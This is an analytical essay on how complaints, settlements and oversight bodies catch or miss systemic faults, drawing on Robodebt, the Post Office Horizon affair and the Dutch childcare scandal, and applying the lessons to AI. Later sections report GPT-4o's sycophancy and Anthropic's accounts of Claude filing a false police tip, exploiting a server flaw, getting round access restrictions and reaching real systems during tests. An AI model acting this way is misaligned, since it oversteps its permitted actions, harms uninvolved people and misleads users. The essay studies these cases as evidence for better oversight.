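A bank that quietly settles each complaint about a frozen account may never notice that the complaints have a common cause, or may notice and not disclose it. Lawyers were arguing about this danger long before anyone complained about AI. Checking a random sample of frozen accounts could find mistakes that nobody had appealed.

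### What the public loses when a dispute settles

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss is the best-known critic of private settlement. In *Against Settlement* (1984), he argued that judges not only resolve disputes but also interpret the law and apply it in public, which they can't do once the two sides have settled. Nobody then establishes what happened, and the next person with the same problem has to start again.

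Fiss also doubted that a poorer party's consent to a deal means much. Suppose the savings club organiser would probably win £1,000 from the bank in court, but would spend £300 on the case. The bank can offer her £700, and she gains nothing by refusing. If her rent is due tomorrow, it can offer even less. Fiss accepted that money influences trials too, but a judge can at least ask questions and call witnesses that the poorer side overlooked.

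A settlement is also a weak basis for changing how an organisation works. Fiss's example was a 1920 agreement that restricted American meatpacking companies. When a judge considered relaxing it in 1960, he had to work out what the original danger had been, because there had never been a full trial. If the bank settled a case by promising to change its fraud model, a judge later enforcing that promise would have no finding about what had been wrong with the model.

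In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, Menkel-Meadow (1995) replied that such critics compare real settlements with ideal courts, which she called "litigation romanticism". The dispute belongs to the people in it, and they may want an apology, a new contract or simply privacy. A woman who alleges sexual harassment may not want her private life to become material for a public debate. Courts tend to turn every harm into a sum of money. They also keep a good deal secret, since judges can order the parties to keep documents confidential, while many settlements are public.

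The philosopher David Luban, whom Menkel-Meadow was answering, accepted that a modern society has to settle most of its disputes, but wanted the settlements and the facts behind them to be open. That seems right for automated systems. When a bank and a customer settle a dispute about a fraud model, they close a question that matters to every other customer the model scores, whereas two neighbours who settle a quarrel over a fence affect hardly anyone else. Still, it would be unfair to make the customer go through a trial she doesn't want for the benefit of people she has never met.

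### The lawsuits over chatbots and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users chat with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company did too little to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, or to respond when he mentioned harming himself. Other families sued as well. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the company, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others.

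Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over teen suicides in what a court filing called a "mediated settlement in principle" (quoted in AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The dispute began in open court but ended through mediation, and the parties did not disclose the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings.

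Fiss would say the public lost a great deal. No court decided whether the chatbots' design contributed to the deaths or which features were dangerous. The families' lawyers argued that Google shared the blame because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there, but no court decided that either. OpenAI faces similar lawsuits, and neither side has a finding from these cases to use.

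But Character.AI changed its product without any such finding. In October 2025, three months before the settlements, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company, since American regulators were also investigating chatbots' effects on children by then. The families' lawyers had doubts about how the company would carry out the ban. The settlements did not silence the families, whose lawyers said in a joint statement with the company that the families would keep campaigning for safer AI.

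Private settlements do not bind public authorities. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Their filing cites a complaint by Kentucky that draws on the company's own records, so some of what a trial might have revealed may still come out.

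One defendant's settlement also doesn't always prevent a trial of similar claims against others. Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) describes how TikTok and Snap settled a lawsuit over social media addiction shortly before the trial, leaving YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, to face trial.

These families had lawyers, journalists and a public court file before they settled. People who complain to a government department usually have none of these.

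### How Robodebt invented debts

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services started using an automated system, which critics called Robodebt, to look for people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show earnings for a whole year. The system divided the year's earnings by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

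Suppose a man earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports this correctly. Averaging spreads his $26,000 evenly over the year, assigning him $1,000 for every fortnight. The table shows the effect under a simplified benefit that pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned.

| | Each fortnight with work | Each fortnight without work |
|---|---|---|
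| What he earned and reported | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed he earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he correctly received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $100 | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $500 |

Over 13 fortnights without work, his apparent overpayment comes to $6,500, although he owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

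The department invited people to correct the system's figures before it demanded money. In practice, this shifted the burden of proof from the department to them. They had to show that they had not worked in a particular fortnight, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the department demanded the money. According to The New Daily (2023), it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

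### Rulings that the public never saw

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, then a minister, told the Australian parliament that tribunal members had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. Shorten was a political opponent of the government that had introduced the scheme, but the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, also found that such rulings existed and that the department disregarded them.

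The department could have challenged these rulings before the tribunal's second tier. The Canberra Times explains that this would have made the cases public. Instead, the department let the rulings stand and went on averaging other people's earnings. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal, and that the lack of appeals spared the government bad publicity.

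The robodebt appeals channel worked quite well for those who used it and did nothing for everyone else. A woman who won had her debt set aside, but her neighbour, with the same pattern of earnings and the same false debt, could not read the ruling and might have paid. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the head of the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read an important 2017 tribunal decision, which found that the debts were not legally enforceable.

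### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation on its own initiative, and the department paused the scheme to make improvements. An inquiry like this should have been able to find a fault that individual appeals had left uncorrected. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully. The department resumed it and kept it running for more than two years.

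Part of the explanation emerged in March 2026 in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. When the Ombudsman asked for documents, staff drafted a reply that included this advice and more favourable advice from 2017. Someone removed the 2014 advice before the reply went out, and a senior official later conceded that she had probably made or ordered the change.

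The Ombudsman's staff then asked specifically for the 2014 advice. The department sent it with an explanation falsely implying that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The commission found that the official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

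An official's lie does not fully explain why the Ombudsman failed. The commission found a draft of the Ombudsman's report with an appendix that described how averaging worked, identified its defects and concluded that the law did not authorise it. The published report left out the appendix, and nobody has explained why. The Ombudsman's own lawyers had apparently found the central fault despite the misleading answers, but the public read the opposite conclusion.

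The scheme began to collapse only in September 2019, when the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, found that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Two months later, the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had conceded the case, so the outcome resembled a settlement, but it included a public declaration that other people could rely on. The following year, the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with Robodebt's victims.

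In a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission called it disheartening that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not really hindered Robodebt. The Australian Government later acknowledged that such checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court ruled.

### The Post Office and its accounting software

Britain's state-owned Post Office began using an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Most branches were run by self-employed postmasters. If Horizon showed £3,000 more than a branch had in its till, the Post Office usually required the postmaster to pay the difference. Horizon had bugs that could create such shortfalls, but the Post Office treated its figures as reliable and prosecuted hundreds of people for theft or false accounting. Many postmasters later recalled helpline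 staff telling them that nobody else was having the problem.

In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of investigators the Post Office had hired under pressure from members of parliament, reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office then set up a complaints and mediation scheme, and about 150 people applied. The Post Office investigated each application and wrote a report on the branch, Second Sight reviewed the case, and a working group with an independent chair considered whether it was suitable for mediation.

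This procedure split a question about one computer system into roughly 150 questions about what had happened in individual branches. The Post Office could often suggest that a postmaster or an assistant had made a mistake, and the postmaster could seldom disprove it because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the technical records. Even a successful mediation would have been confidential and shown only that the Post Office was willing to compromise with one person. Someone had to examine the cases together, as Second Sight was trying to do.

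In March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group and ended Second Sight's contract. It offered to mediate most of the remaining cases, but generally excluded those of people with criminal convictions, who had probably suffered the most. It continued to deny that Horizon had a systemic fault.

Instead, 555 claimants went to court. In December 2019 they settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and on repaying the investors who had financed the case. A few days later the judge published his ruling that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. The ruling helped other postmasters far more than the settlement did, because people could use it to challenge their convictions. This strongly supports Fiss, although the claimants had to fund a finding that benefited everyone.

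### Compensation offers that rose when people refused them

The Post Office later set up a scheme to compensate people who had lost money because of Horizon, and promised them "full and fair" redress. The Post Office Inquiry examined how well the company had kept that promise.

By the end of July 2024 the scheme had made 2,895 offers, and claimants had accepted 2,424 of them, or 84%. This high acceptance rate hid dissatisfaction with the offers. In a survey for the inquiry, 59% of those who had accepted an offer were dissatisfied with the amount, and only 15% had accepted because they were satisfied with it. Williams suggested, much as Fiss had forty years earlier, that people may accept a low offer because they are worn down, anxious about the process or desperate to avoid financial ruin.

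People with small claims were the most likely to be offered exactly what they had asked for. This happened to 73% of those who claimed less than £20,000, 37% of those who claimed between £20,000 and £60,000, and 26% of those who claimed more than £100,000. Lawyers for some claimants also gave the inquiry examples of first offers that rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant refused. The lawyers chose these cases to support their argument, so the examples don't show how common such increases were. But a scheme that carefully assessed what was fair before making its first offer should rarely need to add £100,000 later.

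The Post Office did not pay for claimants' legal advice before it made an offer, and Williams thought this had probably led some people to leave losses out of their claims. An offer that matched such a claim could still have been too low.

A later change avoided some of these arguments by offering a fixed £75,000 to anyone who qualified. About 1,800 people who had already settled for less became entitled to a top-up. Williams thought many of them would receive more than they had lost, and he feared that the growing cost might make officials less generous towards people with much larger losses. A fixed sum is quick to pay and takes little effort to claim, but paying it doesn't establish what went wrong in each branch.

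### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority suspected fraud at a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. Dutch parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority could demand back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A family a few hundred euros short could therefore owe as much as one that had invented its childcare bills.

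The national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated the treatment of 232 of these families. In August 2017 he reported that the authority had been disproportionately harsh and recommended that it apologise and compensate them. One of the authority's legal advisers had recommended compensation that spring, in a memo that stayed secret for years. The authority did not pay the families then. It took reporting by journalists and persistent questions from two members of parliament to show that the same harsh treatment had affected tens of thousands of parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

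The complaint channel did not hide the fault here, because Van Zutphen found serious mistreatment and described it in public. But he could only recommend a remedy. English councils carry out nearly all of their ombudsman's recommendations, but the Dutch case is a reason not to assume that every public body will.

The courts did no better. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the rule that a small shortfall could cost parents the whole benefit. Its public, binding judgments strengthened the authority's position for years. Fiss's argument depends on judges eventually reaching the right answer, which took years in this case.

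The ombudsman's report dealt mainly with decisions by the authority's staff. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the authority also used an algorithm to choose which applications to check, and that the algorithm treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. A mother could complain that her benefit had stopped, but she could not see that an algorithm had counted her nationality against her. Enough complaints about stopped payments might have revealed that families with foreign backgrounds were over-represented, but only if someone had recorded nationality and looked for a pattern.

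### How organisations keep a dispute small

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. They took cases from earlier research, news reports and a database of AI incidents, and kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands. They coded who complained, how the organisation responded and what changed.

Organisations commonly resisted challenges to their systems, and some of their tactics resemble what happened in Australia and Britain. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home care hours for nearly half of the people it assessed. State officials made exceptions for individuals who sued, but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm. They also argued that people had to use the state's own appeals process before going to court. The state's supreme court rejected this argument, but an organisation can use an informal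 channel in this way to delay a challenge to the whole system. The state eventually abandoned the algorithm.

Idaho refused to reveal the formula it used to set budgets for disabled people's care, claiming it was a trade secret. The people affected changed tactics and argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they won a settlement that required Idaho to replace the system, but the state had not fully done so by 2026.

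The self-driving car company Cruise misled California's regulators more directly. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a road, the company left out key details when it reported the accident.

The table lists five ways a fault can survive even though people complain. The last column matters because a fault the organisation knows about calls for a different response from one nobody has noticed.

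| Mechanism | Example | Who could see the wider fault |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case concession | Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued, but kept its algorithm | State officials |
| Unpublished rulings | The Australian tribunal rejected averaging in decisions the public couldn't read | Tribunal members and the department |
| Secrecy | The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of Horizon's technical records | Some of their staff |
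| Burden of proof | Australians had to find old payslips to disprove a debt | Perhaps nobody, since the department did not have to check |
| Misled overseers | An Australian official misrepresented old legal advice to the Ombudsman | Officials who knew the advice and the scheme |

In most of these examples, someone inside the organisation knew enough to be worried. Better analysis of complaints would not have helped much if managers wanted to keep the system, but it would have been more useful if the organisation had never checked for failures.

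### Faults that organisations corrected quickly

Pi and colleagues also found four cases in which an organisation dropped or changed its system within a year. In 2020 Stanford's hospital used an algorithm to allocate its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and only seven went to its resident doctors, many of whom treated COVID-19 patients. The doctors protested and the hospital changed its plan. That summer the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades, and used their teachers' assessments instead. The other two cases were chatbots that their operators shut down: Tessa, which the American eating disorders association had defended at first, and Lee-Luda in South Korea.

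According to Pi and colleagues, the harm in all four cases was immediate, people could easily tell who was responsible, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. The pupils had a further advantage over people who received Robodebt letters because they all got their grades on the same day. They compared them with their classmates' grades and their teachers' predictions, so they could see the pattern before anyone had answered a complaint.

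But these organisations were responding to street protests, news coverage and social media posts. The four cases show that people can get a bad system changed quickly, not that a confidential complaints process would have done the same.

The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot shows that an informal channel can make a failure public. The chatbot gave a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which is inexpensive and largely informal. In 2024 a tribunal member rejected the airline's argument and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. Because the tribunal publishes its decisions, companies around the world learned that they might be held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers.

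### How typical are the scandals?

Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch affair are famous because complaints failed to stop them for so long. A fault that a complaints team corrects within a week rarely makes the news. Suppose complaints led to a correction in 990 of every 1,000 faulty systems, and the other ten became national scandals. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that complaint channels always fail. The same ten scandals could occur in a country where complaints corrected only 100 faulty systems and the other 890 stayed hidden, and public inquiries would not show which country had the better complaint channels.

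Pi and colleagues' sample has a similar limitation, as they acknowledge. They searched for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit" and relied on public sources, so they would have missed most quiet corrections and most people who gave up. Their cases are good evidence of which tactics organisations use, but not of how often.

The scandals also mostly involved simple software. Robodebt averaged income by dividing it by 26, and Horizon kept accounts. Only the Dutch authority's risk algorithm much resembled the systems that banks and employers now buy. Tribunal members could explain in a few sentences why Robodebt's averaging was wrong, yet the department kept using it. A bank customer whose account freezes because of a complex mixture of signals would find it much harder to identify the fault, which could make the lesson for AI more worrying.

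However, AI systems may have one advantage over Horizon. A postmaster could not replay a bad night's transactions on a corrected system. If a bank keeps its fraud model and the data it used, an investigator could rerun the model on a thousand savings clubs and count how many it flags. This would not depend on the clubs' organisers finding one another, but the bank would have to give the investigator access.

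## What can developers learn from complaints?

The company that developed the bank's fraud model could test it on a thousand made-up savings clubs without asking anyone's permission. But its engineers would first have to know that savings clubs were worth testing, and people with frozen accounts complain to the bank rather than to the developer.

A complaint about an AI system may point to a simple mistake, such as code that misreads a date, or to misalignment, which means that the system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Suppose a bank wants a model that catches fraud and leaves honest customers alone, but the developer trained it on past payments with a heavy penalty for missing a fraud and almost none for flagging a genuine payment. Training would then do little to discourage the model from flagging payments to savings clubs, and it would keep flagging them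 even if the code had no bugs. The customer's complaint would look the same in either case. An engineer might fix the date error in an afternoon, but to correct the misalignment the developer would have to change what the training rewards.

### How a complaint gets lost on its way to the developer

The customer tells the bank that it froze her account for no reason. The employee who answers checks her payments, unfreezes the account and closes the case. If the bank's software has only one category for such cases, perhaps "account restricted", he files hers with those of people who forgot their passwords, and only his notes mention the savings club.

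Someone at the bank then has to read many such notes together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that this step is necessary because one person's experience often makes sense only when compared with others'. Many reporting systems skip this step and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

Suppose an analyst at the bank does spot the savings clubs. She tells the colleague who manages the software contract, and he asks the developer to reduce false alarms. An engineer can't do much with that request. To reproduce the fault, he needs the payments, the model version and the bank's threshold, but the bank may not want to send customers' transactions to a supplier. He may also reply that the bank set its threshold too low. He could well be right, and if so, the bank could prevent many of the freezes without changing the model.

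Even if an engineer gets the payment records, the payments may be marked wrongly. Fraud models commonly learn from past payments that someone has marked as fraudulent or genuine. If the employee unfroze the customer's account but left her payments marked as suspected fraud, the next version of the model will learn that savings clubs look like fraud, even though she won her complaint. If the developer does produce a better model, it still has to check that the new model catches as much fraud as the old one, and each bank has to install it.

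There seem to be no good figures on how many complaints get lost at each stage. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study that involved the online marketplace eBay, notes that there is little research on how companies should design feedback channels for released products. According to the paper, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on many AI products produce plentiful but shallow feedback. A thumbs-down could mean that an answer was false, rude or slow, or that the chatbot refused to answer. The bank has the opposite problem, because its complaint files describe a few cases in detail.

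### Why fewer complaints can mean more harm

Suppose the developer does get a count of complaints from each group of customers. The expected number from a group is its size multiplied by its harm rate and its reporting rate, the share of harmed people who report. The table shows this calculation for two groups of bank customers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
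| Harm rate (wrongful freezes) | 1%, or 100 people | 3%, or 300 people |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 20 | 15 |

The model harms three times as many people in group B, but a developer who saw only the reports would think it treated group B better. Groups can easily differ this much in how readily they report, as the New York neighbourhoods did with fallen trees.

Collecting more complaints would not solve the problem. In a single month, chance could easily reverse the order of 20 and 15. After ten such months, the expected totals would be 200 and 150, a gap that chance would rarely produce, so the developer would be more confident of the wrong conclusion. To work out a group's harm rate, the developer would have to divide its reports by its size and its reporting rate, but the complaint files don't contain the reporting rate.

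Mistaken complaints distort the comparison further. If 0.2% of the 9,900 people in group A whom the model treated correctly also complained, the group's reports would double to about 40.

Training a model to reduce complaints could do serious harm. Preventing one wrongful freeze prevents 0.2 complaints on average in group A, but only 0.05 in group B. Training would therefore reward preventing one wrongful freeze in group A as much as preventing four in group B, and would tend to shift the model's mistakes towards people who rarely complain. Complaints would fall, and the bank might well take that as a sign of improvement.

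### Testing reports as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to look for systemic harm in a stream of individual reports. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system handled. If men under 30 are 5% of the people who had a vaccine but send in 15% of the reports of a side effect, they are over-represented by a factor of three. The analyst sets a threshold, β, and tests whether a group's over-representation exceeds it.

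The analyst wants to raise an alarm as early as possible, so she checks after every report. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking would make a false alarm increasingly likely. Dai and colleagues instead use sequential tests, which allow constant checking. The test that worked best overall resembles a series of bets.

The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and bets before each report that it will come from a man under 30. She has set β at 2, so the odds are fair if these men send exactly 10% of the reports. With a moderate bet, her money grows by 45% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 5% when it doesn't. If the men send 10% of the reports, she can expect to break even, since (0.1 × 1.45) + (0.9 × 0.95) = 1. If they send 30%, her money typically grows by about 8% per report.

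She raises an alarm when her money reaches the number of groups divided by the risk of a false alarm she will accept. With 29 groups and a 10% risk of ever wrongly flagging any group, the threshold is £290, which she would typically reach after about 75 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, but not necessarily that it suffers more harm. To infer greater harm, the analyst has to assume a limit on how unevenly people report. A reporting rate is the number of reports divided by the number of harmed people. If a group's reporting rate is at most *b* times the whole population's, and its over-representation exceeds β, its harm rate is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% (*b* = 1.25) and a group's over-representation exceeds 1.75, that group suffers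 harm at least 40% more often than average, because 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

The two groups at the bank show why the choice of *b* matters. Group A's harm rate is half the average, but it makes up half of the customers and sends 20 of the 35 reports, so its over-representation is 1.14. An analyst who assumed that everyone reports equally would wrongly conclude that group A suffers 14% more harm than average. Group A produces 0.2 reports per harmed person, compared with 0.0875 for all customers, so *b* has to be at least 2.29. Dividing 1.14 by 2.29 gives the correct ratio, 0.5. Group B's harm rate is 1.5 times the average, but it sends less than its share of the reports, so the test would not flag it at any useful setting. A cautious choice of *b* keeps the test from wrongly flagging a group that reports often, but doesn't help it detect a harmed group that rarely reports.

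The method also requires the analyst to know how large each group is. A bank knows its customers' ages but probably not which of them run savings clubs, so someone would have to think of the clubs first and find a way to recognise them from their payments. The basic version assumes that reports are independent and follow a pattern that doesn't change, though Dai and colleagues explain that they can relax these assumptions. A news story that prompted one community to complain would change the pattern. If the model wrongly froze accounts equally often in every group, no group would stand out.

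### How well the test worked

Dai and colleagues first replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

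This result is good, but it benefited from hindsight. The analysis covered only reports that mentioned myocarditis, whereas an official in early 2021 would have needed some reason to suspect it, perhaps from doctors' case studies. The American vaccine database also includes reports that manufacturers and health professionals must submit, and banks' software suppliers have no comparable source.

The second test used American mortgage applications made in 2019 to three of the largest lenders. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. Since nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, the researchers simulated them in three ways. In one version, well-qualified applicants were the most likely to report a refusal, in another every refused applicant reported, and in the third the least qualified were the most likely to report. The table gives the betting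 test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. The harm rates are for the first group the test flagged, relative to the average for all applicants.

| Who reports | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | Harm rate | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly well-qualified applicants | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
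| Mostly poorly qualified applicants | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test generally found groups that lenders had treated worse than average, even when most reports came from people with weak cases. A faster test was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had a harm rate only 5% above average.

In the simulation, applicants' decisions to report depended on their finances. Real people may also keep quiet because they write English poorly or distrust banks, which the simulation did not cover. A large lender might receive several hundred reports, but a bank with only 100 complaints about frozen accounts could easily wait years for an alarm about a small group.

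### How users' approval helped make ChatGPT sycophantic

Complaints have exposed faults in AI systems faster when many people encountered the same fault at once. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and users complained that it had become sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. User feedback had also helped cause the problem, which makes the company's explanation especially useful.

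OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in part of the training, the model writes answers to a prompt, various reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be a risk to people's mental health.

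A rating measures whether someone liked an answer, and people can like an answer that harms them. Suppose a man asks a model whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The model could praise his courage or ask how he would pay his rent if the restaurant failed. If 80% of users approve of the first answer and 60% approve of the second, training on ratings alone will favour praise. If the man loses his savings a year later, he is unlikely to go back and change his thumbs-up. This is a fairly pure case of misalignment, since OpenAI wanted a helpful model but one of its training signals rewarded pleasing answers.

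User approval misled OpenAI again when it tested the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

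OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

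Few complaints about a bank's fraud model could reach its developer so quickly. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so nobody had to pass the complaints on to another company. It still had the old version, and very many people had noticed the same change in the same few days. If the model had been sycophantic from the start, users would have had nothing to compare it with and might have complained much less.

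Restoring the old version did not in itself prevent a repeat. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, but it would not catch advice they never connect with what went wrong, because they may stay satisfied with the chatbot.

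### Harm that nobody knows to complain about

People also don't complain about things they never see. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

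The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. A complaint is very unlikely to have revealed the problem, because the victim's family had no way of seeing the tip. An officer who read it might well have blamed a human prankster, and even a detective who spent a week on a more plausible false tip might not have traced it to Anthropic.

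Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and notified each government agency involved. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training to make this less likely. Anthropic found this evidence of a misaligned tendency in its own tests and internal use, without needing a complaint from anyone affected.

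A developer can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly and left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, and found three of the incidents. The search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation.

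Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the first scan having covered the right signs and on the judgement of one of the company's own models.

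### What other sources of evidence catch

Developers can also use audits, incident databases and outside flaw reports to look for faults. An audit is a planned check of a system's decisions, ideally by someone independent. An incident database collects accounts of failures at many companies. An outside flaw report comes from someone who has tested a system and found a fault, whether or not the fault has harmed them.

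| Source | What it catches well | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that people notice, and facts the system didn't have | Hidden or welcome harm, and groups that rarely complain |
| User ratings | Sudden changes in what users like | The reason for a rating, and harm to people who aren't users |
| Monitoring | Actions that nobody outside the company saw | Effects on people's lives, and behaviour the search wasn't designed to find |
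| Audits | Error rates, including among people who never complain | Faults that appear later or outside the sample |
| Incident databases | Serious failures that reach the news | Common, minor harms, and how often any fault occurs |
| Outside flaw reports | Faults that a skilled tester can demonstrate | How many people the fault has harmed, and systems outsiders cannot test |

In 2021 journalists at The Markup did something like an audit of the mortgage data that Dai and colleagues later used, and found substantial racial disparities in loan approvals, even after allowing for applicants' finances. But the journalists relied on records that American lenders have to make public, and they published two years after the refusals. Outsiders have no such records for most hiring tools or fraud models.

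The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely on formal documents or news reports about AI failures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) contrasts them with a method that searches social media for people's own accounts, which appear as soon as users decide to share them. The search found surges of posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions, after particular product releases and platform changes. These posts could reach a developer well before a journalist or an ombudsman did. But a post about a frozen account, like a complaint, will probably name only the bank, not the developer of the AI it used.

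Outside testers can find a fault before it harms anyone. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Outside testers are also better placed than complainants to tell engineers how to reproduce a fault. But they can test only the systems they have access to, and they may never think to try a case involving a savings club.

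Monitoring would probably miss the error with savings clubs too. If the bank's logs record a high risk score, a frozen account and no money lost to fraud, a wrongful freeze looks the same as a successful one. The customer's complaint adds that the payments came from her relatives. An engineer who knew this could test the model on savings club payments and learn far more about the fault than from the number of complaints.

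## Which design features turn complaints into corrections?

An engineer's knowledge of the savings clubs helps only if the complaint reaches him and someone is willing and able to act on what he finds. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives two conditions for redress when several organisations supply an AI system. The necessary parties must agree to the remedy or be compelled to accept it, and the remedy must be physically, technically and legally possible. If a bank wants to correct a model it doesn't own, the model's owner must also agree or be compelled to accept the correction.

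### The United Nations criteria

The best-known list of features for a complaint process is in Principle 31 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The list has eight criteria, and the last applies only to processes that companies help to run. The table applies these criteria to the bank.

| Criterion | What it asks of the bank |
|---|---|
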